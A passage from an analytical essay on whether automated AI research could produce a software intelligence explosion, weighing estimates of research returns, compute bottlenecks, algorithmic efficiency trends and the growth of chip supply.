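| Speed at which compute accumulates | +0.55% | +0.55% | +1.1% |

Neither stock can raise its own percentage growth rate alone, since 0.8 and 0.55 are both below 1. But if both stocks rise by 1%, the amount added to each per unit of time rises by 1.1%. Because these additions rise by a larger percentage than the stocks themselves, the percentage growth rates of both stocks rise.

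The example is simple because equal increases in the two stocks produce equal increases in speed. In general, one has to find the mix of increases at which every stock's speed rises by the same multiple of that stock's own increase. The largest such multiple is the table's dominant eigenvalue, and progress accelerates by itself if it is above 1. If AI brought in no extra money to spend on chips, the second row would contain only zeros, the eigenvalue would be 0.8 and progress would slow down.

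In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. This result holds even with bottlenecks if the automation of further tasks advances quickly enough, but much of the disagreement is about how fast automation will advance. The eigenvalue also does not account for delays, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory.

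The same reasoning applies to loops that connect companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers laboratories that reuse one another's software, exchange scientific results and hire from the same pool of people. An advance at one laboratory can make a second more productive, and some of the second laboratory's gains then benefit the first. The industry can therefore pass the threshold even if no laboratory would pass it alone. A company that measures only its own loop could correctly find a value below 1 while the value for the whole industry is above 1.

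### Growth that never reaches infinity

Equations other than the power law allow super-exponential growth without a finite-time singularity. The main example that Ord gives is growth in proportion to A log A. Adding 1 to the logarithm lets the example start at the same pace as the others:

dA/dt = kA(1 + log A)

With k at 1.1 as before, efficiency is 7.4 after one year, 66 after eighteen months, about 3,000 after two years and 200 billion after three. It stays above the p = 1.5 curve until around year 1.7, yet it is finite at every date.

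The reason is that the doubling times here shrink too slowly. They roughly follow the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series has no limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. With p = 1.5, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant percentage, so their sum is finite. Ord's general test is to write the speed of growth as f(A) and add up the time needed for every gain from the starting level to infinity, which is the integral of 1/f(A). There is a singularity if the total is finite and f(A) stays positive throughout.

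Ord suggests that this intermediate kind of growth could arise, for example, if there are A AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. He admits that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily prevent this. He thinks such growth would matter little if improvement were continuous, but that it becomes the normal case once each trip round the feedback loop takes some minimum time.

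His test implies that an elasticity measured today cannot show on its own whether a singularity will follow, because it describes the loop only at its present level, while a singularity depends on the loop's behaviour at every later level. In the example above, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A starts at 2 and gradually falls towards 1. Someone who measured both curves on the first day would get 2 for the curve that never blows up and 1.5 for the one that does.

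A low measured value of p can also mislead. Suppose p is 0.8 until efficiency has risen tenfold and 1.5 after that, perhaps because AI learns to do the last few research tasks. Progress slows for the first 2.7 years, and a careful observer finds nothing alarming, but the model blows up less than three years after that.

Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He recommends also watching whether the elasticity is rising or falling. His objection seems to affect the strongest claim most. If other inputs are fixed, an elasticity above 1 establishes that the loop is accelerating now, but it can't show how long the acceleration will last. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the current acceleration notable.

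### What happens when the measure changes

Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that A runs 1, 3, 9, 27, 81. The base-3 logarithm of A is then 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The first series grows exponentially and the second linearly, though both measure the same algorithms. In the equation, p is 1 for A and 0 for its logarithm.

Real measures differ in this way. A chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength that determines the odds of winning. Ord notes that papers describe progress in computer chess as linear because Elo ratings have risen along a roughly straight line. They could equally have called it exponential, since the odds of beating a fixed opponent multiplied at a steady rate. Similarly, the logarithm of the kA(1 + log A) curve grows only exponentially. So a claim that progress is super-exponential means little unless the speaker names the scale and gives a reason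 for using it. Algorithmic efficiency has a less arbitrary scale than most measures because it counts something physical, the compute saved.

A singularity is harder to remove, because if A passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. The logarithm can still stay small until shortly before that date. In the p = 1.5 example, A is 7,900 at year 1.8 and its natural logarithm is 9, but both go to infinity about a week later.

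Some changes of measure do remove the infinity. Imagine a system that fails once in 10 tasks, then once in 100, then never. The average number of tasks between failures goes from 10 to 100 to infinity, while the success rate goes from 90% to 99% to 100%. The first measure does become infinite, but only because the system has stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the first measure. If the horizon became infinite, the AI would complete the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less compute.

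## Estimating the returns to research

Researchers have to estimate from history whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. If progress is steady, they can divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The easiest way to do this is to count doublings. If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill did this for language models in 2025, measuring research effort by OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 and its staff by about 2.3. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so combined effort grew by a factor of 3.2 a year. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Dividing 1.58 doublings of efficiency by 1.66 doublings of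 effort gives an r of 0.96.

When both rates are near threefold, r is near 1, and a modest change to either rate moves it across 1. The table repeats the calculation with other figures. Its rows cover rates of progress from 2 to 50 times a year, which is Ho's 80% range for the current rate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort means staff (2.3× a year) | r if effort combines both (3.2×) | r if effort means compute (3.7×) |
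|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 50× | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

If growth is 3 times a year, whether the estimate of r is above or below 1 depends on how research effort is measured. The measure also affects how high r must be for the loop to sustain itself. Automated researchers add labour, but on a fixed stock of chips they add no compute, so if research effort includes compute, r has to be well above 1.

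### Evidence from the wider economy

The best-known evidence on research returns comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with the growth it produced in various industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising while the productivity of research fell. For example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

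The chip example implies a high r, although it sounds like strong evidence against an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, so r was close to 5. Ideas did get harder to find, so β was above zero, but an explosion in the simple model only requires β to be smaller than λ.

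The figure for the American economy as a whole is much lower. Economists measure the economy's technology by total factor productivity, roughly the output from a given amount of labour and capital. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculate from the same team's data that productivity grew 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew 5.15%. That makes r about 0.27, and the team's own method gives 0.32. At these values, research effort must double three or four times for productivity to double once, and a feedback loop would quickly fade.

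Even this low figure is uncertain. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the data, they got an r of about 0.25 but could not rule out that effort, measured this way, had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). One difficulty is that effort and productivity rose together smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations.

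### Evidence from software

Software is closer to the case that matters here. Erdil and colleagues had their best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains since 2013 into compute saved, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, and the ratio of these growth rates gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted the full equation to 255 data points, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

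The growth-ratio method failed because Stockfish's rate of progress was not steady. The fitted exponents are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. With those values, increasing testing by 23% each year is not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas when progress is 55% a year, so the growth rate falls by about 17% a year. Dividing average growth rates during such a slowdown overestimates r. In the long run, the same growth in testing would support progress of only about 19% a year.

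Unlike the data for the American economy, the chess data show a link between effort and progress (p = 0.004). This may be partly because developers test more when the program seems to be improving, and the study does not correct for this.

Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress for four other kinds of software. These included SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources. The researchers started from a very wide range of possible values for r and used that average to narrow it. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field.

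| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate is also the crudest. It applies the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware to algorithms, based on a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Chess, which has by far the most data, is the only one of the five software fields with a central estimate below 1. I would give it more weight than any single row of the table, although a chess program is not much like a language model.

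The separate values of λ and β are even less certain. For computer vision, the central estimate of λ is 1.41, with a 90% range from 0.29 to 6.02. Chan and colleagues used a value close to 1.41 in their 17-month calculation, so their result depends on a number that the data hardly constrain.

Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models, measuring effort by papers on language processing. Their central estimate was higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and its 90% range lay above 1. But their calculation from OpenAI's growth gave 0.96. Both estimates are for language models and differ mainly in how they measure effort.

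Eth and Davidson point out that such estimates assume algorithms improve only threefold a year, which they consider conservative. A faster rate would raise r.

The estimates so far also count only the compute that research saves, not any increase in the automated researchers' capability. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden's follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, treats efficiency improvements alone as a separate case. Including gains in intelligence could raise r a great deal if smarter researchers are much more productive. But Ho and Whitfill note that it could also lower r, because intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute.

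### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which covers only pretraining, for models released between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached the same central estimate in 2025. Their data mostly reflect pretraining but include some gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to be helpful or to reason.

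Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* isolates the effect of algorithms by holding data and model size fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached a given score with less compute than any before them. Ho's newer figure of 10 times a year is a best guess for all stages of training, and he says it might change from day to day.

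| Estimate | Gain per year | What it counts | r if effort grows 3.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 0.4 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× (1.5–64×) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× (2–40×) | Mostly pretraining, some post-training | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 10× (2–50×) | All training, including post-training | 2.0 |
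| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025, including post-training | 2.4–3.6 |

MIRI's figure is the least suitable for estimating r. A small model can catch up with little compute by learning from a large model's output, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the large model. An intelligence explosion requires progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from.

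Estimates that agree may also be measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that look almost identical. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that progress is fourfold a year, and a study based on open models and falling prices found a threefold yearly gain. The guess and the price-based calculation do little to confirm Epoch AI's estimate, which concerns training compute.

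Replacing 3 with 10 roughly doubles r if the figure for effort stays the same, because r depends on the number of doublings, and growing tenfold takes 2.1 times as many doublings as growing threefold. Epoch AI's article says instead that the change should raise estimates of r several-fold. Even a doubling may be too much for the historical estimates. Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the recent rise of post-training, in which case the new rate should not be compared with effort from earlier years.

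### Progress as a residual

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from the improvement in models that training compute does not explain, rather than observing it directly. An error in measuring compute or capability therefore makes the estimate of algorithmic efficiency wrong too.

The simplest method is to choose a level of capability and measure how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Often only a handful of models can be compared, and a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or about 244-million-fold in a year.

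The main alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, which requires assumptions about how compute, time and capability are related. In one paper, Ho assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result substantially in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Both methods also depend on benchmarks, and developers can tune an AI system to score well on those without improving it as much for real work.

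The residual includes better training data as well as better algorithms. It can also include gains from using existing methods in larger training runs, because some methods save more compute as models grow. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold a year and research effort grows 3.2-fold, but half of the doublings in efficiency come from larger runs. Research then accounts for a 3.2-fold gain a year, and r falls from 2 back to 1.

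Research effort is no easier to measure. Counting papers leaves out unpublished work inside companies, while counting OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out what the company learns from others. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision research. Effort at AI companies has probably grown faster than effort in universities, so a broader measure would grow more slowly and give a higher r. If total effort only doubled each year, threefold progress would imply an r of 1.6 instead of 0.96.

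A deeper problem is that the effects of researchers and chips are hard to separate, because laboratories steadily added both at the same time. Suppose again that efficiency tripled each year while staff grew 2.3 times and compute 3.7 times. The extra researchers may have found all the improvements, in which case millions of automated researchers could be extremely valuable. But the improvements may have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed, and then more researchers without more chips would add almost nothing.

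Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute doesn't solve this problem, because they inferred it from what laboratories spend rather than from observing what each input contributed. They assumed that in a competitive market, an input's share of spending reflects its contribution. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. A broader accounting gave about 75%, and they used the average of the two.

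### Experiments that could separate the causes

Ho and Whitfill proposed an experiment to break the link. A laboratory could randomly assign research teams different compute budgets and compare how much they improve the algorithms. If teams with half the compute make nearly as much progress, extra researchers could achieve a lot with a fixed stock of chips. If they make only half as much progress, compute is the main constraint.

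They also suggested controlled tests of how much progress comes from better data, and tests of whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. These experiments would not fix every problem with the model, and they could be very expensive, because testing a method at frontier scale takes a frontier-scale training run, which few organisations can afford.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran some of these experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they removed important innovations from that period and measured how much efficiency was lost. These innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. The team estimated from the literature that other innovations added less than another factor of 10, for a total gain of less than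 100-fold. Further experiments suggested that much of the gap between this total and the 22,000-fold estimate comes from methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

This is better evidence than a fitted trend, because the team changed the algorithms and observed the effect. But their largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ operations, and they extrapolated to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as many. They also relied on earlier studies to estimate the contribution of better data, and they left out post-training.

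No one seems to have run the randomised test of compute budgets, at least in public. In February 2026 Epoch AI still listed several areas that needed work, including how compute shortages affect researchers, larger-scale experiments and a measurement of progress in post-training. In September Cunningham and colleagues named how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories as one of the biggest unknowns. They think the companies could measure it and publish the result.

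## Checking the assumption about computing power

Laboratories added researchers and chips at the same time, so their history cannot show what adding researchers alone would have achieved. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers could rise a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same. Progress would then keep accelerating only if the new researchers could manage well enough without more experiments, and if better algorithms were valuable enough without larger training runs. Otherwise, an explosion would need more chips, and its speed would depend partly on how fast companies could get them.

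### More researchers, same chips

Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. It compared the estimated cost of those runs with total spending of about $5 billion, a figure that is partly a projection because it comes from documents investors saw in September 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before selling shares. Final runs took 12% of it at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The remainder covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

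Heavy spending on experiments does not prove that researchers could make no progress without them. A laboratory that could replace half its experiments with careful thought might still run them all if computing were cheap enough. It is more useful to estimate how much progress would speed up if labour became abundant but compute did not.

Economists often answer such questions with a formula known as CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

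speed of progress = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute and L is cognitive labour, and both equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters at the start, and ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when ρ is below zero and substitutes when it is above zero.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, leaving a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 1/0.5, or 2, so unlimited researchers of unlimited ability would only double the speed of progress. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

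| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | no ceiling |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI had used an estimate of −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved even tenfold.

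The weights matter almost as much as ρ. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. If it has a weight of one-third, the ceiling rises to 243.

An acceleration can also end long before the speed of progress gets near the ceiling. If the CES formula with equal weights replaces research effort in Jones's equation, 1% more labour at first adds only 0.5% to research effort, so the returns to research, r, must be above 2, rather than 1, for the loop to sustain itself. This threshold stays at 2 if ρ = 0, but if ρ is negative it rises as labour grows, following the formula 1 + L^(−ρ). At ρ = −0.2, r has to be above 2.6 once labour has grown tenfold, above 3.5 at a hundredfold and above 5 at a thousandfold. Estimates of r for language models rarely come near 5, so progress would have stopped accelerating by the time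 labour had grown a thousandfold. It would then be ten times as fast as at the start, leaving aside the rising difficulty of new ideas.

If compute has a weight of two-thirds, r must exceed 3 even at ρ = 0. Ho and Whitfill make this adjustment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. All these thresholds assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency only doubles the labour. If better algorithms also produced cleverer researchers, so that doubling efficiency quadrupled the effective labour, the required r would be half as high at any given amount of labour.

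### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from the behaviour of AI companies how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the ceiling applies. When σ is below 1, their model allows a software explosion only if each discovery makes the next one easier, and then human researchers could set one off without any AI.

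The method estimates σ from how companies respond to changes in relative prices. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will keep the same ratio. If σ is 2.58, this doubling raises compute per employee sixfold.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, pay from company accounts and job listings, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. They fitted two versions of the model. The first uses labour and compute as the inputs to research. The second replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. This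 version assumes that researchers learn less from experiments on tiny models as the best models grow.

| Data | σ, using compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions give opposite answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought so much of it that its share of spending rose, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers. But frontier models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Companies still devoted a rising share of spending to these experiments, which suggests that researchers need them. A σ below zero is impossible in theory, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from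 zero, the value for inputs that are useless without each other.

Neither answer is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant, although the model needs that number to vary. They concede that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also makes compute per employee track training compute almost automatically. This leaves little variation for prices to explain, so a σ near zero is less surprising than it looks.

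The first version also has problems. If it described research correctly, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result, but the result changed substantially. Whitfill and Wu also call their results qualitatively similar in every test, but the 0.89 in the table's last row is below 1, which indicates complements. Taken literally, and with equal weights, it implies a ceiling of about 300 times, though its margin of error includes 1.

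### Can small experiments do the job?

The CES formula can also be tested against the history of AI research. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current boom, the compute available for AI experiments has grown perhaps a hundred-millionfold, and the labour a few thousandfold. If the two had equal weight in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that 1% more compute would speed up research by less than 0.02%, and no sensible company would spend most of its research budget on compute. Calculating backwards from today's spending avoids that result, but it implies that extra researchers would have added almost nothing in 2012. A strongly negative ρ therefore fits badly with a decade in which laboratories wanted both more compute and more researchers.

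This is a good objection to a CES model that uses raw compute, but a weaker one to a model that uses near-frontier experiments. Researchers can't run a hundred million times more near-frontier experiments than before, because frontier models have grown too. Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can therefore still argue that only large experiments count. Whether that is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small ones.

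Davidson thinks more efficient algorithms can make up for a fixed supply of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The number of near-frontier experiments does not rise, since the frontier model benefits from the same improvement, but he doubts that this matters. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is weaker evidence for a single company, because a laboratory that raises spending on its largest model from $1 million to $100 million can raise spending on experiments in proportion and still run 500 trials at a thousandth of the full size.

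Better choice of experiments could help too. Abundant researchers could design each trial more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and remove waste from every part of the training code. The Forethought note mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, not its median one. The median guess was six times, though none of them had ever worked at such a company. Economists' estimates of ρ leave this effect out because they are based on adding workers, not on making them cleverer.

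Davidson also argues that the CES formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, whereas AI research may have several independent routes to the same goal. If large training experiments need too much computing power, researchers can improve the software that lets a model use tools and check its work, or have models generate better training data. Progress can continue if just one of these routes avoids the shortage. Economists find higher values of ρ over long periods than over short ones, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around the plentiful input. Automated researchers might reorganise a laboratory in weeks, so the higher values might apply to them sooner.

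He settles on ρ between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks, defined as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. He says that such values of ρ make little difference in the early stages. That is fair for the speed of progress, since a thousandfold increase in labour speeds it up tenfold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0. It is less fair for whether progress keeps accelerating, because the required r is 5 at ρ = −0.2 but only 2 at ρ = 0. He rejects more negative values mainly because the ceilings they imply seem too low to him and to researchers he has talked to. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

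Measuring ρ directly would be hard. With equal weights, doubling the labour speeds up research 1.41 times if ρ is 0 and 1.33 times if ρ is −1. An experiment that doubled the size of some research teams could easily miss that difference. With a hundred times the labour, the figures are 10 and 2, which would be easy to tell apart, but no laboratory can hire a hundred times as many people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in such experiments because it is cheaper. It would also allow much larger changes. Laboratories already make this substitution informally. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that runs AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. The company evidently thinks the AI labour is worth the chips it uses, although the starting share was not public and may have been tiny.

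### Better algorithms without bigger training runs

Even if the researchers keep making discoveries, those discoveries may be worth less on a fixed stock of chips than similar ones were in the past. Gundlach and colleagues reached this view by comparing two designs for language models. The older design, called an LSTM, processes text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier pieces. The transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's chatbots, can relate any piece of a passage directly to any other.

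The team trained small LSTMs and modern transformers at several sizes and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this widening gap to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of 77. By contrast, a transformer built from early components lagged behind a modern one by about the same factor at every size.

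At 2023 budgets, switching from LSTMs to transformers increases efficiency by an estimated 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributes another 3.7-fold, and this gain also grows with scale in the relevant range. All the other innovations together contribute 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,400-fold, short of the 22,000-fold that the team set out to explain. These numbers depend on a long extrapolation, and LSTMs might have done better with the years of tuning that transformers have had. The team still found that most of the gain depends on scale when it made the difference between the two designs 25% larger or smaller.

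Larger training runs can therefore look like better algorithms, and the size of this effect depends on the baseline model. Suppose a company uses the same type of transformer every year and only makes the training run bigger. Its measured efficiency improves by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM with the same compute, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, but by 0% a year if the baseline is a slightly simpler transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

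Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show how badly this could mislead a forecast. The usual formula equates capability with effective compute, A × T, where T is training compute. The toy model replaces it with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Good algorithms are of use only to someone with enough compute to exploit them.

| A | T | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
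|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The formulas agree in the first two rows. In the third, making the algorithms a hundred times better adds nothing in the toy model, because compute caps capability at T². In the fourth, ten times the compute raises capability a hundredfold. A researcher who divided capability by compute would conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold between the third row and the fourth, although A had not changed. If she used that figure to predict how fast automated researchers could improve AI on fixed hardware, her prediction would be far too high.

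Real algorithms are more helpful than this extreme case. A laboratory that moved from LSTMs to transformers on a fixed 2023 budget would have got the whole 352-fold gain at once. With T fixed, that gain would not grow further, so the laboratory would have to keep finding new designs of similar importance, and there have been very few. It might also fail to recognise them, because an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. A shortage of compute for experiments and a dependence on large training runs would therefore make each other worse.

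Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because their employers kept making those runs larger. Only academic laboratories with small budgets had much reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. If AI systems had to improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips, they would look for those methods instead and might find them.

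The evidence from fixed targets is mixed. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which supports the reply because GPT-2 is a small model by today's standards and the target never changed. The evidence from image recognition supports it less. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The estimate of r for computer vision used a doubling time of nine months. With 15 months and the same growth in research effort, r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.8.

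Cunningham and colleagues write that the work on LSTMs and transformers "conclusively" refutes the usual formula. That seems too strong for experiments on models with fewer than 30 million weights. But the dependence on scale is plausible enough that estimates of r from the years of rapid scaling are probably too high for a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing. The size of the overestimate depends on what researchers would find if they searched for other kinds of improvement, and no one has tested that at a large scale.

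### How fast the stock can grow

Even if progress does need more chips, the supply is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI also estimates that the part spent on research has grown more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

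These figures show growth that is fast but not accelerating. The wider argument, in which AI earns the money for its own chips, requires the percentage growth rate to rise. A single laboratory can achieve that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI at present. Once its share can't rise any further, Epoch AI points out, continued scaling would require the whole world to build computing capacity faster. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

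Suppose spending on computing power is $1 trillion a year and each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year. To keep computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, spending has to grow about 2.4-fold a year. It would pass $100 trillion, close to the size of the entire world economy today, in less than six years. AI might make the economy much larger in that time, but then the forecast depends on AI transforming the economy before the chips meant to produce that transformation have arrived. This limit still allows two or three more years of rapid growth.

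Local opposition is a smaller obstacle so far. Communities blocked at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancelled projects over the last three years were worth $85 billion, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The $85 billion is less than a tenth of one year's spending at the present rate. These figures are little help in judging electricity supply, and a shortage of electricity can hold up a data centre even when its owner has the money and the chips.

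What would a slowdown do to AI progress? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two facts about 2019 to 2025. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute for research and training grew at a steady exponential rate. They assume that capability depends on effective compute and that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. More chips then help twice, by allowing larger training runs and by speeding up the search for algorithms:

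growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, about 0.45 in their data, and r is about 0.95. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the equation gives a doubling time of just under eight months, close to the observed seven. If the growth rate of compute halves, the doubling time rises to almost 16 months.

The equation requires e to stay constant as models grow. To check this, the three researchers looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models use the same algorithms and differ only in size. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, although the benefit of extra compute seemed to shrink a little for the largest models.

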